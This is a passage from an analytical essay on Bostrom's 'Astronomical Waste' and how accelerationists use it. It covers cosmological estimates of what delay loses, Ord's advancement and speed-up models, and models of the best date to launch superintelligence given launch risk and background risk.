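Critics often complain that accelerationists miss the part of "Astronomical Waste" where Bostrom puts safety ahead of speed. Whether this is fair depends on how each accelerationist uses the paper's premises.

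| Position | Delay loses astronomical value | Avoiding catastrophe matters more than speed | Slowing AI would make the future safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinking universe, as critics report it | Accepts | Leaves out | Leaves out |
| Verdon and e/acc | Accepts the scale, measured in energy, but mostly warns of stopping for good | Compatible, with stagnation as the catastrophe | Denies |
| Andreessen, 2023 | Doesn't need it, since he counts preventable deaths | Doesn't need to dispute it, since he denies that AI will destroy the world | Sees no catastrophe to prevent |
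| Barnett, 2026 | Sets it aside as too hard to predict | Accepts for asteroids, denies for AI | Mostly denies |

The complaint that accelerationists read only the first half of "Astronomical Waste" fits the shrinking-universe view, because anyone who had understood the paper's later reversal would have to explain why extinction doesn't outweigh the loss of a few galaxies. It doesn't apply to Barnett, who spends much of his essay answering the passage he supposedly skipped. It is unclear whether Andreessen read that far, but he doesn't base his argument on the first half either.

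It is less clear whether e/acc has used or rejected the argument. Verdon and bayeslord don't mention Bostrom in their manifesto, and Verdon didn't bring him up with Hsu. But their readers have argued over the reversal. One told them that even a thousand years of careful discussion would lose far less than a small chance of turning the universe into the wrong thing. A reader defending the manifesto called this fair, but answered that a natural or man-made disaster might destroy civilization during those thousand years. This reader was appealing to background risk and assuming Bostrom's way of weighing delay, but didn't try to show that the danger of waiting exceeds the safety it would bring.

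Selective reading is easier to see in e/acc's response to Bostrom's newer work. According to Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development*, Verdon praised *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an endorsement of acceleration and said that deceleration is the greatest existential risk. Bostrom argues in the paper that very long delays are seldom best, but he advises "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching advanced AI quickly and then being ready to slow down before putting it to full use. Verdon has taken up only the first half of that advice. Bostrom also focuses mainly on the interests of people who already exist, so he isn't retracting what he wrote in 2003 about people who might exist in the future.

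## How much of the universe a year of delay loses

Bostrom's annual loss rate of one in a billion is based on a round number for the lifespan of galaxies, billions of years. Cosmology gives a better estimate, which has to include both the energy that stars release without anyone using it and the galaxies that the expansion of space carries out of reach. In the Virgo Supercluster, the region Bostrom counted, almost all of the loss is unused starlight, because expansion won't cut our own group of galaxies off from the rest for around 100 billion years.

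### Starlight and fuel

The sun is nearly halfway through a life of about ten billion years, so each year it gives off about one part in five billion of the light it has left. Almost all of that light escapes into empty space. A civilization that lived on sunlight would lose that share if it delayed building its solar collectors by a year. The share is far smaller for the smallest red dwarf stars, which burn for trillions of years.

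A more advanced civilization might not need starlight. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, calculate that a typical star turns only about 0.07% of its mass into radiation over its whole life. Most of the rest is still there afterwards, and mass is a form of energy. Ord describes one way to extract that energy, which is to let matter spiral into a black hole. The matter gives off 5.7% of its mass as light, about eighty times the fraction a star radiates. Nobody knows how to build a power station that does this. For a civilization that did, letting a sun-like star burn for a year would waste only about one part in 15 trillion of the star's mass.

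Bostrom's figure depends on the future ending at a fixed date, and a supply of stored fuel doesn't set one. A civilization that arrives a year late still has almost all of its fuel and can run out a year later than it otherwise would have, so it loses only the fuel that dissipated during the delay.

Starlight accounts for only part of the loss. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that about 2.5% of the mass now going into new stars ends up in black holes, where a civilization might still extract energy from it but couldn't build anything out of it. Galaxies also lose gas through winds, though the amount is uncertain. These losses also build up over billions of years.

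### Galaxies that slip out of reach

Gravity holds the Milky Way and its 54 neighbors together in the Local Group, so the expansion of the universe won't separate them. But the distances between such groups are growing, and on the standard model dark energy is speeding this up. Eventually those distances will double every 12 billion years.

As space expands, light takes longer to cross the space between distant galaxies. When distances have doubled, light will take two years to cross a stretch that takes one year today, and after the next doubling it will take four. If expansion had already settled at its final pace, a ray of light leaving Earth now would cross about 8.7 billion light years, measured in today's distances, in its first 12 billion years, 4.3 billion in the next 12 billion, and 2.2 billion in the 12 billion after that. The total would never pass 17.3 billion, however long the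 ray traveled.

The general formula adds up the map distance covered at each moment, from today into the infinite future:

Greatest reach = ∫ c dt / a(t)

Here c is the speed of light and a(t) is the size of space at time t compared with today. Ord uses the measured history of expansion, whose rate is not yet constant, to calculate that the edge of the affectable universe is 16.5 billion light years away.

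Light that leaves today can travel 16.5 billion light years, measured in today's distances. Light that leaves a year later misses the first year of that journey, which would have covered a full light year, so its reach is one light year shorter. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the share of volume lost is three times the share of radius lost. That is 3 ÷ 16.5 billion, or one part in 5.5 billion. Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion, about three galaxies a year out of some 20 billion. The annual loss rate is then 0.0000000002, a fifth of Bostrom's.

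Real ships would be slower than light, so they could reach much less of the universe, but a year's delay would lose the same fraction of what they could reach. At a tenth of light speed, they could get only a tenth as far and so reach a thousandth of the volume, but a year's delay would also cut their reach by a tenth of a light year instead of a whole one. Ord finds that this holds for any speed above about 2% of light speed.

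By Ord's count, delay loses thousands of stars every second, but this is a tiny share of the affectable universe. If the affectable universe were the size of the Earth, a year's loss would be a surface layer less than half a millimeter thick. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, rejects a "grand strategy of haste" for this reason.

Michael Dickens (2024), in *Where I Am Donating in 2024*, reaches the same answer with a harsher assumption. He supposes that the region we can reach will be usable for only another billion years, and that its volume is proportional to the cube of the time left. A hundred-year delay then leaves 99.99997% of it, compared with 99.999998% at Ord's rate. Dickens concludes that speeding up AI isn't worth it even if the chance of AI catastrophe is only 0.001%. He assumes the extra century would make AI safe, but the delay would make up for its losses if it removed just 3%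 of that risk.

At Ord's rate, a ten-year pause makes up for the galaxies it loses if it raises the chance of survival from 80% to 80.00000016%, or if it improves what humanity does with each galaxy by one part in 500 million. The losses become large only over much longer delays. It takes about 50 million years to lose 1% of the galaxies and a billion years to lose 20%. After 150 billion years, only the Local Group is still reachable.

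It would also take 30 billion years to get to half of the reachable galaxies, even at the speed of light. Most of their stars will burn unused for billions of years whether the ships leave this century or ten thousand years from now.

All of this assumes that the density of dark energy stays constant. Ord notes that measurements agree with this to within about 10% but can't yet exclude the alternatives. If the acceleration turned out to be a measurement error, there would be no fixed limit on how far ships could go, and delay wouldn't put any galaxy permanently out of reach. If dark energy grew stronger, expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms, so humanity would have less time and each year would be worth more.

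### Saving energy for a colder universe

Sandberg and colleagues suggest that we see no aliens because advanced civilizations have gathered their resources and gone dormant until the universe is colder. They call this aestivation, the word for sleeping through a hot summer.

The idea depends on Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy cost for erasing one bit of information:

Energy per bit erased = k × T × ln 2

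T is the temperature of the surroundings and k is Boltzmann's constant. Computers can in principle avoid most erasures, but they still need some to correct errors and clear memory. The radiation left over from the Big Bang now keeps space at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In 1.4 trillion years, space will have cooled to around 10^-30 degrees above absolute zero, and the same amount of energy will then erase about 10^30 times as many bits. By this arithmetic, the mass-energy of the Earth alone, saved until then, would power more computation than the mass-energy of the whole observable universe would today.

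If that is right, a civilization of software minds has little reason to use energy now, and fuel left in the ground or in a star isn't wasted. Its best plan would be to expand soon, because galaxies keep receding while it waits, and to use the energy later. A civilization with modest aims could stay at home and wait.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that waiting gains nothing yet. Erasing a bit moves disorder (entropy) somewhere else, and the energy this takes depends on temperature only if the disorder goes into the background radiation. Today's universe has plenty of other places to put it. For example, an engine running on the heat that flows between two objects at different temperatures can erase bits and move the disorder into the cooler object, without using the background radiation. This works equally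 well in any era, until the two objects reach the same temperature.

According to Bennett and colleagues, a civilization should consider waiting only after it has taken control of all the matter it can reach and run it down completely. Until then, the cooling of space is another reason to take control of more matter, including matter that is already inert. They add that the same reasoning applies to any activity that uses up order, such as moving stars to make art.

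The objection looks sound for the universe as it is now, and Ord adds that hardware may never work reliably at such temperatures. But the dispute is about when to spend energy. Both sides think a civilization that wants as much as possible should collect matter early, and neither gives a reason to change Ord's estimate of how much a year's delay puts out of reach.

### If someone else gets there first

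The estimates so far assume that the galaxies are empty. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, argue that alien civilizations already occupy many of them. They begin with the observation that humans seem to have appeared early. Advanced life probably needs several very unlikely steps, and if it needs n of them, the chance that all have happened by a given time rises with the nth power of that time. Most advanced life should then appear much later than us, on planets whose stars outlast the sun.

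The "grabby aliens" model offers an explanation for why humans appeared so early in the universe's history. In this model, grabby civilizations expand quickly, change how the space they occupy looks, and prevent other species from evolving there. If they will soon fill the universe, any species that sees an empty sky must have evolved early. We don't see them because they expand at more than half the speed of light, so by the time their light reached us, they would usually have been close behind it.

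Hanson and colleagues fit this model to the evidence and estimate that grabby civilizations now control 40% to 50% of the universe's volume, and that each will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Our descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

We would lose more by delaying if we had neighbors like these. Suppose that if we set out now, our frontier would meet a neighbor's in 200 million years, with both moving at the same speed. If we leave a year late, the neighbor travels unopposed for an extra year, and the frontiers meet half a year's travel closer to Earth. The radius of our territory shrinks by one part in 400 million and its volume by about one part in 130 million. If the meeting is 2 billion years away, the volume shrinks by one part in 1.3 billion. These rates are roughly four to forty times Ord's, and they overstate the loss somewhat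 because they treat the nearest neighbor as if it surrounded us. Even at the highest rate, a ten-year pause makes up for this loss if it raises the chance of survival from 80% to 80.000006%.

The model depends heavily on one observation, the date humans appeared. Hanson and colleagues acknowledge that this date is not surprising if advanced life needs very few unlikely steps and planets don't stay habitable for much longer than Earth. Their argument from the empty sky also assumes that expansion is easy to see. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) questions this assumption because machines could spread without harvesting energy on the scale of whole galaxies, in which case some of the matter that looks unused to us might already be claimed.

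For a total utilitarian, the loss also depends on whether aliens settle the galaxies we miss, and on how good their lives are. If their lives are as good as ours would have been, our late start loses almost nothing. If they are half as good, it loses half as much as it would if those galaxies stayed empty. The same discount applies to extinction, because aliens would eventually settle the space that humanity never reached. The discount therefore nearly cancels out, like the value per year in the break-even rule.

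The discount still affects whether to work on preventing extinction rather than on other causes. A 2007 post on the Bayesian Investor Blog accepted that Bostrom's case for devoting philanthropy to preventing extinction would fail if intelligent life very probably occupied most of the universe already, but found no plausible argument for a probability that high.

### From AI to the first launch

A delay in AI loses part of the universe only if it delays the ships. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) estimate how soon the ships could leave, using technology that doesn't exist yet but seems consistent with known physics. In their scenario, machines land on Mercury with one square kilometer of solar panels and start mining. They turn the planet into thin mirrors orbiting the sun, and the energy from each batch speeds up the mining of the next. If each batch takes five years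 to process and place, the machines would use up all of Mercury in about 31 years, most of it in the last four.

The swarm of mirrors would then power the launch. Each probe would carry a rocket to slow down on arrival and a 30-gram device that can copy itself. Probes would fly to each galaxy without stopping at others on the way. Once there, the device would build its own swarm and send copies of itself to the other stars in that galaxy.

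| Launch speed (share of light speed) | Rocket used for slowing down | Mass of each probe | Galaxies in reach | Time to collect the launch energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Nuclear fission | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| 80% | Nuclear fusion | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours |
| 99% | Antimatter | 5 kilograms | 4.1 billion | 2 hours 20 minutes |

These totals are lower than Ord's 20 billion partly because Armstrong and Sandberg count only bright galaxies. If the device weighed 500 tonnes instead of 30 grams, collecting the energy for the fusion launch would take about 11,400 years, which is still very short on a cosmic timescale.

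The plan assumes artificial intelligence and self-copying machines, both of which Armstrong and Sandberg expect humans to have within the next few millennia. Once the machines exist, the launch could follow within decades. If superintelligence is the only thing holding up expansion, delaying AI by a year delays expansion by about a year.

The loss could easily be smaller. Work on mining, rockets and solar power can continue while AI is paused. The Mercury schedule starts with one square kilometer of solar panels, so a society that built thousands of square kilometers during a ten-year pause would recover some of the lost time. Something other than AI might also determine when probes leave. People might take a century to agree on who may claim other galaxies, or wait for faster probes.

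Faster probes would be well worth a long delay. Increasing their speed from 80% to 99% of the speed of light multiplies the number of galaxies they can reach by more than five. A civilization that spent a billion years making that improvement would lose about a fifth of the galaxies to cosmic expansion, but would still reach four times as many as if it had launched the slower probes immediately.

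A pause could also delay expansion into space by more than its own length if it held back other sciences needed for space travel. But suppose humanity never builds superintelligence, survives anyway, and takes ten thousand years longer to launch its probes by other means. At Ord's rate, it would lose 0.0002% of the reachable galaxies.

### If colonization is impossible

Nobody has built a machine that can copy itself from asteroid material, let alone one that still works after millions of years in space. Armstrong and Sandberg admit that their fission rocket may be the least conservative part of the design, because a small drop in its efficiency would greatly reduce its ability to slow the probe.

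Colonization might also be limited to the Milky Way, which ships may never leave if they can't exceed about 0.2% of light speed. In that case, the expansion of the universe would put no resources out of our reach, because on the standard model it doesn't pull individual galaxies apart. Delay would lose only the resources that dissipate within our own galaxy.

If nobody can ever settle another star, delay wastes none of the resources beyond our solar system, which would remove the cosmic part of the case for haste. The case for safety would be smaller but wouldn't disappear, because extinction would still lose all the future lives Earth could support. Hanson and colleagues say Earth can support complex life for about 1.1 billion more years. With ten billion people alive at a time, each living for a century, that is room for about 10^17 lives.

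Doubts about whether space colonization is possible slightly strengthen the case for safety over speed. If there is a one in ten chance that it is possible, the expected loss from delaying it is a tenth of what it would be if colonization were certain to be possible. The expected loss from extinction falls by a little less, because extinction would also end humanity's future on Earth.

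## Whether reaching the future sooner adds value

The break-even rule assumes a fixed end date, so the case for haste depends partly on what finally ends humanity. People who argue about the pace of technology seldom discuss this. Ord has worked out how much depends on it, and he argues in Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) that this dependence undermines a standard argument for progress.

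### The area under the curve

Ord draws a graph with time along the bottom and the value humanity produces each year on the vertical axis. A total utilitarian would measure that value as happiness minus suffering, added up over everyone alive that year. Someone else might include art, knowledge or the environment. The area under the curve, from today until humanity's end, is the value of the future:

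Value of the future = average value per year × number of years

The method works for any theory on which value is roughly measurable and each part of it belongs to a particular time. It can't represent a theory that ranks futures by the average wellbeing of everyone who will ever live.

An advancement shifts the whole curve earlier. If everything advances by a year, humanity has the science, wealth and institutions in 2039 that it would otherwise have had in 2040, and it stays a year ahead permanently. A delay shifts the curve later, losing roughly what an advancement of the same length would gain.

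Suppose first that the end date is fixed. Call the value of the coming year A and the value of all the later years B. Let C be the value humanity would have produced in the year after the end date if it had survived that long. A one-year advancement skips A and adds C:

Value without the advancement = A + B

Value with the advancement = B + C

Gain = C − A ≈ (final value per year − present value per year) × years gained

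If humanity produces 1 unit of value a year today and 10 units a year at the end, the advancement replaces a year worth 1 unit with a year worth 10, for a gain of 9 units. The formula is approximate because value changes during the year, but the error is small unless value is changing very fast.

The formula doesn't include the length of the future, so the gain is 9 whether humanity lasts a million years or a billion. Being a year ahead makes life slightly better at every later date while the curve is rising, but those improvements add up to only C − A, because everything in the middle of the curve happens either way.

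Reducing the risk of extinction is different because its benefit is proportional to the total value of the future. Suppose humanity soon reaches 10 units of value a year and stays there for a million years, for a total of about 10 million. Raising the chance of survival by one part in a million is then worth 10 units, about the same as a one-year advancement. If the future lasts a billion years instead, the same increase in the chance of survival is worth 10,000 units, while the advancement is still worth 9.

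Ord thinks the one-in-a-million improvement would be much easier to achieve. Advancing every kind of progress by a year might take as much work as everyone alive does in a year, and he expects even well-chosen projects to gain only days. That may be too pessimistic for AI, since a few companies or governments could plausibly change the arrival date of superintelligence by a year. But a decision of that size would very likely also raise or lower the chance of survival by at least one in a million.

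### How high the curve goes

An advancement can still be worth a great deal in absolute terms if the future is much better than the present. In their 2019 working paper *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, the philosophers Greaves and MacAskill compare two possibilities. If the population stays near its present size and wellbeing levels off within a few thousand years, advancing progress has only a modest benefit. If humanity settles the Milky Way and ends up with 10^17 people whose lives are ten times as good as ours, one extra year at that level is worth more than 100,000 times as much as the entire lives of everyone alive today.

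As in the break-even rule, though, a taller curve doesn't by itself favor speed over safety. Over a long future, an advancement can compete with risk reduction only if the final years are far better than the average year. Steady expansion into space wouldn't make them that much better. If value per year grew with the volume of an expanding sphere, it would rise with the cube of time, and the final year would be worth four times the average. Advancing a million-year future by one year would then add as much value as raising the chance of survival by four parts in a million.

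If value per year grew exponentially, by 1% annually until the end, being a year ahead would make every later year 1% better, which is as good as raising the chance of survival by 1%. But after ten thousand years of such growth, a year would be worth about 10^43 times as much as this one. Ord doubts that value can grow exponentially for that long.

### Endings that come sooner

Now suppose that humanity is going to invent something that destroys it soon afterwards. Advancing everything by a year brings the invention forward too, so humanity skips A and never gets C:

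Value with the advancement = B

Gain = −A ≈ −(present value per year) × years gained

In the example, the advancement now loses 1 instead of gaining 9. The Forethought essay compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving. You get to the best songs sooner, but you hear one fewer song. Skipping the year is a benefit only if humanity currently does more harm than good, as someone who gives great weight to the suffering of farmed animals might think.

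The death of the sun, a supervolcano and an asteroid impact are fixed endings, because their dates don't depend on how advanced we are. Nuclear war, a dangerous invention, the exhaustion of resources and a slow decline under accumulated bureaucracy or decadence would tend to come sooner if we developed faster. Forethought's essay takes no position on which kind of ending is more likely. It suggests that economists overlooked the question because their models usually let progress continue forever, so there is always a better year to bring forward. Ord finds this uncomfortably like a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with later investors' money.

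Hurrying can be worthwhile even if a fixed ending is unlikely. Let q be the chance that the end date is fixed. Combining the two results gives:

Expected gain per year advanced = q × final value per year − present value per year

If the final years are ten times as good as the present, an advancement has positive expected value whenever q is above 10%. By Bostrom's conservative estimate, a settled supercluster would hold 10^23 people, compared with fewer than 10^10 today, so a one in ten trillion chance of a fixed ending would be enough. The objection is therefore much weaker against a total utilitarian who expects humanity to settle the stars than against someone who expects progress to make life a few times better.

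Superintelligence could kill everyone, in which case building it a year earlier would bring the end forward by a year. If it goes well, humanity might last until the stars burn out. Suppose it has an 80% chance of going well, regardless of when it is built, and that humanity would then spend a million years at full scale. Building it a year earlier would gain 0.8 of a full-scale year in expectation and lose one year at humanity's present scale. But if building it sooner lowered the chance of success from 80% to 79.9999%, the expected loss would be one full-scale year, which is more than the gain.

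AI could also shorten the future gradually. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) includes a model in which the risk of extinction rises with consumption. Extinction is eventually certain, and the faster AI makes the economy grow, the sooner humanity can expect it. Whether the extra wealth is worth the shorter future depends on how quickly additional consumption loses value as people get richer. If each doubling of consumption adds less to welfare than the one before, a planner acting for everyone should accept very little extinction risk, however much AI speeds up growth. If each doubling adds at least as much as the one before, the planner should accept considerably more risk, and faster growth makes AI more attractive. The planner is choosing between a richer future and a longer one, whereas Bostrom's total utilitarian expects faster progress to bring more lives.

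Stored fuel gives a civilization little reason to hurry, but starting a year early increases the number of galaxies it can reach by one part in 5 billion, because galaxies keep moving out of reach. Ord calls this kind of permanent proportional improvement an enhancement. The value of an enhancement grows with the length of the future, as does the value of reducing risk, but an equally small proportional increase in the chance of survival would be worth as much.

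### The temporary advancement in Bostrom's argument

According to Ord, Bostrom's 2003 paper is about a temporary advancement. The new curve runs ahead of the old one while humanity climbs to its full size and rejoins it at the top:

Gain ≈ (value per year at the top − present value per year) × years gained

If humanity advances by a year but its decline still begins on the original date, it skips a year at today's level and gains a year at its peak. Once the decline begins, the future is the same as it would have been without the advancement, so it makes no difference whether an advancement would otherwise have moved the final end date. This temporary advancement can be better than a permanent one. If value falls as the stars die, a permanent advancement also brings the decline forward and adds only a year in a nearly dark universe.

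Bostrom's version therefore avoids the objection about how the future ends, as long as humanity reaches the highest level of development. If a dangerous invention comes before that point, faster progress just brings humanity to it sooner. Staying at the highest level for longer also doesn't make reaching it earlier more valuable, so the comparison with risk reduction is unchanged.

### Permanent speed-ups

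Some people who favor faster progress have in mind more than a head start of a year or two. They want a society that keeps progressing faster. Ord calls this a speed-up. With a 1% speed-up, humanity achieves in 100 years what would have taken 101, and in 1,000 years what would have taken 1,010, so its lead keeps growing. If the end date is fixed:

Gain ≈ (final value per year − average value per year) × (1 − 1/speed) × length of the future

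With a 1% speed-up, humanity gets through a million years of its original history about 9,900 years early and spends the remaining time at the final level. A speed-up can be worth far more than an advancement, and its value can grow with the length of the future.

A speed-up is worth much less if humanity's future is mostly a long plateau, because the final value and the average value are then nearly equal. If the climb to the plateau would have taken ten thousand years, a 1% speed-up gets humanity there about a hundred years sooner, and after that it has little left to improve. If the speed-up also brings the end date forward, humanity passes through the same stages but spends less time in each. Over a million years, humanity then loses about 9,900 years of average value, whereas a one-year advancement would lose only one year at today's level.

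True speed-ups also seem to be rare. Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, points out that if Thomas Edison hadn't invented the light bulb, someone else would have done it later, so his contribution was to give people electric light somewhat earlier. Farming was almost bound to happen, since people developed it independently in at least five parts of the world, and it looks like a speed-up only when compared with a world that never had it. The phonetic alphabet is a better candidate, because people invented it only once. Scholars still disagree about whether the industrial revolution would have happened at all if it hadn't begun as it did.

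If one company builds superintelligence a year before a rival would have, it has advanced history by a year. A world with superintelligence might progress enormously faster than one that never builds it, but an accelerationist who says that someone will build it anyway can't count all the growth that follows as a benefit of hurrying.

In the 2021 version of *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill leave out their earlier discussion of advancing progress and base their case on preventing extinction and shaping superintelligence. They still refer to the "enormous value" of bringing the scientific and industrial revolutions forward, which they think medieval people who cared about the far future would have failed to see. If those revolutions were coming anyway, the value lay in having them sooner. Having them a century earlier would have spared several generations much poverty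 and disease, but it might also have brought nuclear weapons a century earlier.

### Replies in defense of progress

Hurrying might get humanity through a dangerous period sooner. Ord notes that an advancement could be good even if it also brought humanity's end forward, provided that humanity avoided the risk it would have faced in the skipped time. Suppose we face a 0.1% risk of extinction every year until we develop some protective technology. Developing it a year earlier removes a year of that risk and raises our chance of survival by about 0.1%. If our future would otherwise last a million years, that is worth as much as a thousand years of advancement.

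This reply works for dangers that threaten us every year until we can protect ourselves, but not for a danger that comes with an invention, such as a failed launch of superintelligence, which humanity faces whenever the launch happens. Natural disasters fit the reply best, but their yearly risk is small. Greaves and MacAskill cite an estimate of 1 in 150 million for the chance that an asteroid at least ten kilometers wide hits Earth in the next hundred years, and assume a 1% chance that such an impact would cause extinction. Avoiding one year of that risk would raise our chance of survival by less than one in a trillion. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics are larger yearly risks, but they exist because of earlier progress. Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell have modeled when growth reduces such risks faster than it adds to them.

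A second defense is that progress is better than standing still. Forethought's essay accepts that this may be true even if our own inventions eventually destroy us. A humanity that produced 1 unit of value a year for a million years would produce a million units. One that climbed quickly to 10 units a year and destroyed itself after half a million years would produce about five million. Progress would be far better than stagnation, even though moving along the same path a year faster would lose one unit, because the destruction would also come a year sooner. Like the fear of permanent stagnation, this argument counts against a permanent ban on superintelligence but not against a five-year delay.

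It may also be possible to advance some kinds of progress without the others. An extra year of work on defenses against pandemics, or on institutions that can handle dangerous technology, could lengthen the future even if advancing everything by a year would shorten it. The Forethought essay points out that if advancing everything together is harmful and advancing some parts is good, then advancing the remaining parts must be worse than advancing everything. This is awkward for people who favor progress in general, because those remaining parts might include much of the technological and economic progress they most want.

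Beckstead likewise separates the speed of development from changes in the direction of history, which he calls trajectory changes. One of his examples is the United States Constitution, which could easily have been written differently and has been hard to change since. He thinks that improving the values and institutions that later generations inherit might matter as much as preventing extinction. Bostrom replied that getting permanently stuck in a radically worse future already counts as an existential catastrophe, but he conceded that this concept is less useful if likely futures range continuously from bad to good. Beckstead found Bostrom's arguments for ranking speed below existential risk somewhat plausible, so the dispute was mainly about which changes of direction to work on.

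Speeding up AI would itself be a change of direction, because it wouldn't advance everything equally. A law that doubled spending on more capable systems would bring those systems forward without doing the same for the courts, regulators and safety methods that have to deal with them. Putting the extra money into safety methods would instead advance those methods relative to the systems' capabilities. Either change could affect humanity's chance of survival.

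## Whether waiting makes AI safer

Bostrom's conclusion that reducing existential risk matters more than speed supports delaying AI only if delay reduces that risk, so most of the disagreement about slowing AI is about what would happen during the delay.

### The best date to launch

In Damon Binder's 2021 model, humanity can choose which year to launch superintelligence. The chance that the launch causes an existential catastrophe (the launch risk) falls as safety researchers make progress, and a successful launch ends the background risk. Binder didn't count the starlight and galaxies lost to delay, but the model can include them as another yearly loss.

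Suppose the launch risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% of itself each year. After t years it is:

Launch risk = 0.2 × 0.9^t

A one-year wait brings it down to 18%, and a ten-year wait to about 7%. Let L be the share of the future's expected value that each year of waiting loses. Compared with an immediate launch that was certain to succeed, launching after t years is worth:

Expected value = (1 − launch risk) × (1 − L)^t

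The first year of waiting raises the chance of a successful launch from 80% to 82%, a proportional gain of 2.5%. Later years gain less, because they remove a tenth of a smaller risk. Waiting stops paying once the proportional gain has shrunk to L. A fall of 10% over a year is a continuous rate of about 0.105, so this happens when:

0.105 × launch risk ÷ (1 − launch risk) = L

Rearranging gives the launch risk worth accepting, and the time it takes to get there:

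Launch risk on the best date = L ÷ (0.105 + L)

Best wait in years = ln(0.2 ÷ launch risk on the best date) ÷ 0.105

With no background risk, the loss rate L is Bostrom's one in a billion. The best time to launch is then when the launch risk has fallen to about one in 100 million, which takes about 160 years. Ord's lower loss rate of one in five billion would lengthen the wait to about 175 years.

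Adding a background risk of 0.1% a year raises L to 0.001 and shortens the best wait from 160 years to about 29, when the launch risk is just under 1%. Waiting one more year would then reduce the launch risk by about 0.09 percentage points but expose humanity to a 0.1% risk from other dangers. The background risk has such a large effect because the expected loss from it each year is a million times the loss from unused stars. For a total utilitarian, pandemics and nuclear war are therefore a much stronger reason to want superintelligence soon than receding galaxies are.

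In this example, waiting too long does less harm than not waiting at all, even with the background risk. An immediate launch gives humanity an 80% chance of a good future, compared with 96% after a 29-year wait and 85% after a 160-year wait. Waiting is worse than launching immediately only if the wait lasts more than about 220 years.

All of these figures depend on how fast the launch risk falls, and the 10% is only an illustration. Here are the results for other speeds, with the same 20% starting risk:

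| Yearly fall in launch risk | Best wait with no background risk | Best wait with 0.1% background risk | Launch risk accepted in the 0.1% case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| 1% of itself | 1,440 years | 79 years | 9% |
| 10% of itself | 160 years | 29 years | 0.9% |
| 50% of itself | 27 years | 7 years | 0.1% |

If waiting doesn't make AI safer, the best wait is zero. But slow safety progress justifies a longer wait than fast progress, because the gains take longer to collect. With the background risk included, the best wait is zero only when the launch risk falls by less than about 0.4% a year in relative terms. Someone who accepts this framework but opposes any delay has to believe that safety research achieves almost nothing, or that waiting causes harms the model leaves out.

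Binder also considered who chooses when to launch. A government that fears destruction by a rival faces more danger each year than humanity as a whole does. If it put that danger at 1% a year, it would launch after about eight years in this example, at a launch risk of nearly 9%. Binder concluded that a new safety technique could increase the total danger if it made a launch just safe enough to tempt a frightened government, but still too dangerous from humanity's point of view.

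### If the danger never ends

Binder assumed that a successful launch would end the background risk. David Thorstad challenges the value of reducing existential risk, starting from the possibility that risk stays high. If it stayed at 0.1% a year forever, humanity could expect to survive only about a thousand more years, and a 1% relative increase in the chance of survival would justify about ten years of delay instead of ten million.

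Lasting danger weakens the case for safety because it leaves less future to protect, though people usually cite this century's dangers to strengthen that case. If the danger lasts, even eliminating all of one year's risk would be worth only one extra year.

In the 29-year example, the best wait is still 29 years if the yearly danger continues after the launch, provided that a year after superintelligence is worth far more than a year before it. Each year of waiting still loses 0.1% of the future's expected value, because humanity might not survive that year. Continuing danger does shorten the expected future from a billion years to a thousand, which weakens the case for spending money on existential risk rather than on vaccines. If the yearly danger began only with superintelligence, a delay would postpone the danger too and lose almost none of the future's expected value.

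The usual reply to Thorstad is that the danger is temporary. This has opposite implications for AI depending on what ends the danger. If superintelligence ends it, every year of waiting prolongs it. But if the danger were going to end in twenty years anyway, perhaps because of better vaccines and treaties, the best wait in the example would go back up to 160 years, since humanity would face the danger only for the first twenty.

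According to the *Summary* of Thorstad's paper, he objected to Aschenbrenner's growth model because it ties risk to consumption instead of technology. A later version of the model partly addresses this objection, and it is also the most careful argument that moving faster can be safer.

### Speed as a way out of danger

Most economic studies of this tradeoff treat standing still as perfectly safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, start from a world that already has dangerous technology, so that standing still is dangerous too. They let the yearly risk depend on how advanced technology is. The total risk then depends on how long humanity spends at each level:

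Total risk = sum over all levels of (yearly risk at that level × years spent there)

Chance of survival = e^(−total risk)

Suppose humanity can make engineered viruses but can't yet defend against them, and this lasts a hundred years at a risk of 0.2% a year. The annual risks add up to 20%, and the chance of survival is 82%. If all technology advances twice as fast, the defenses arrive after fifty years, the sum of the annual risks halves, and the chance of survival rises to 90%. The danger starts earlier, so the risk in the next few years may well go up, but there are fewer dangerous years. If humanity stopped for good at the stage where it had the viruses but not the defenses, the sum would grow without limit and catastrophe would eventually be certain.

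Wealth could also lower the risk. As people get richer, each additional purchase improves their lives less, while staying alive becomes more valuable, so a richer society should give up more consumption for safety. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) calls this a "pivot to safety". Risk would then rise and later fall, following a Kuznets curve like the one economists have drawn for pollution, which increases as countries industrialize and decreases once they can afford to clean up. Faster growth would make risk start falling sooner.

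Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimizes total risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". A society growing more slowly than that would become both richer and safer by speeding up.

Their result has several conditions, and superintelligence doesn't fit most of them well. One condition is that the risk comes from living at a certain level of technology, as with stockpiles of nuclear weapons, whereas the risk of launching a superintelligence comes all at once. In the example with 10% safety progress, launching after five years instead of ten avoids about 0.5 percentage points of background risk but raises the launch risk from 7% to 12%, which adds about ten times as much risk as it avoids.

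In the 2024 version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's claim is about acceleration that is neutral between sectors, which speeding up AI alone is not. The argument also needs later levels of technology to be safer, and the part about escaping dangerous levels gives no reason to expect that. In his own 2020 abstract, Aschenbrenner acknowledges that catastrophe may be unavoidable if risk grows quickly with the size of the economy while research yields less and less.

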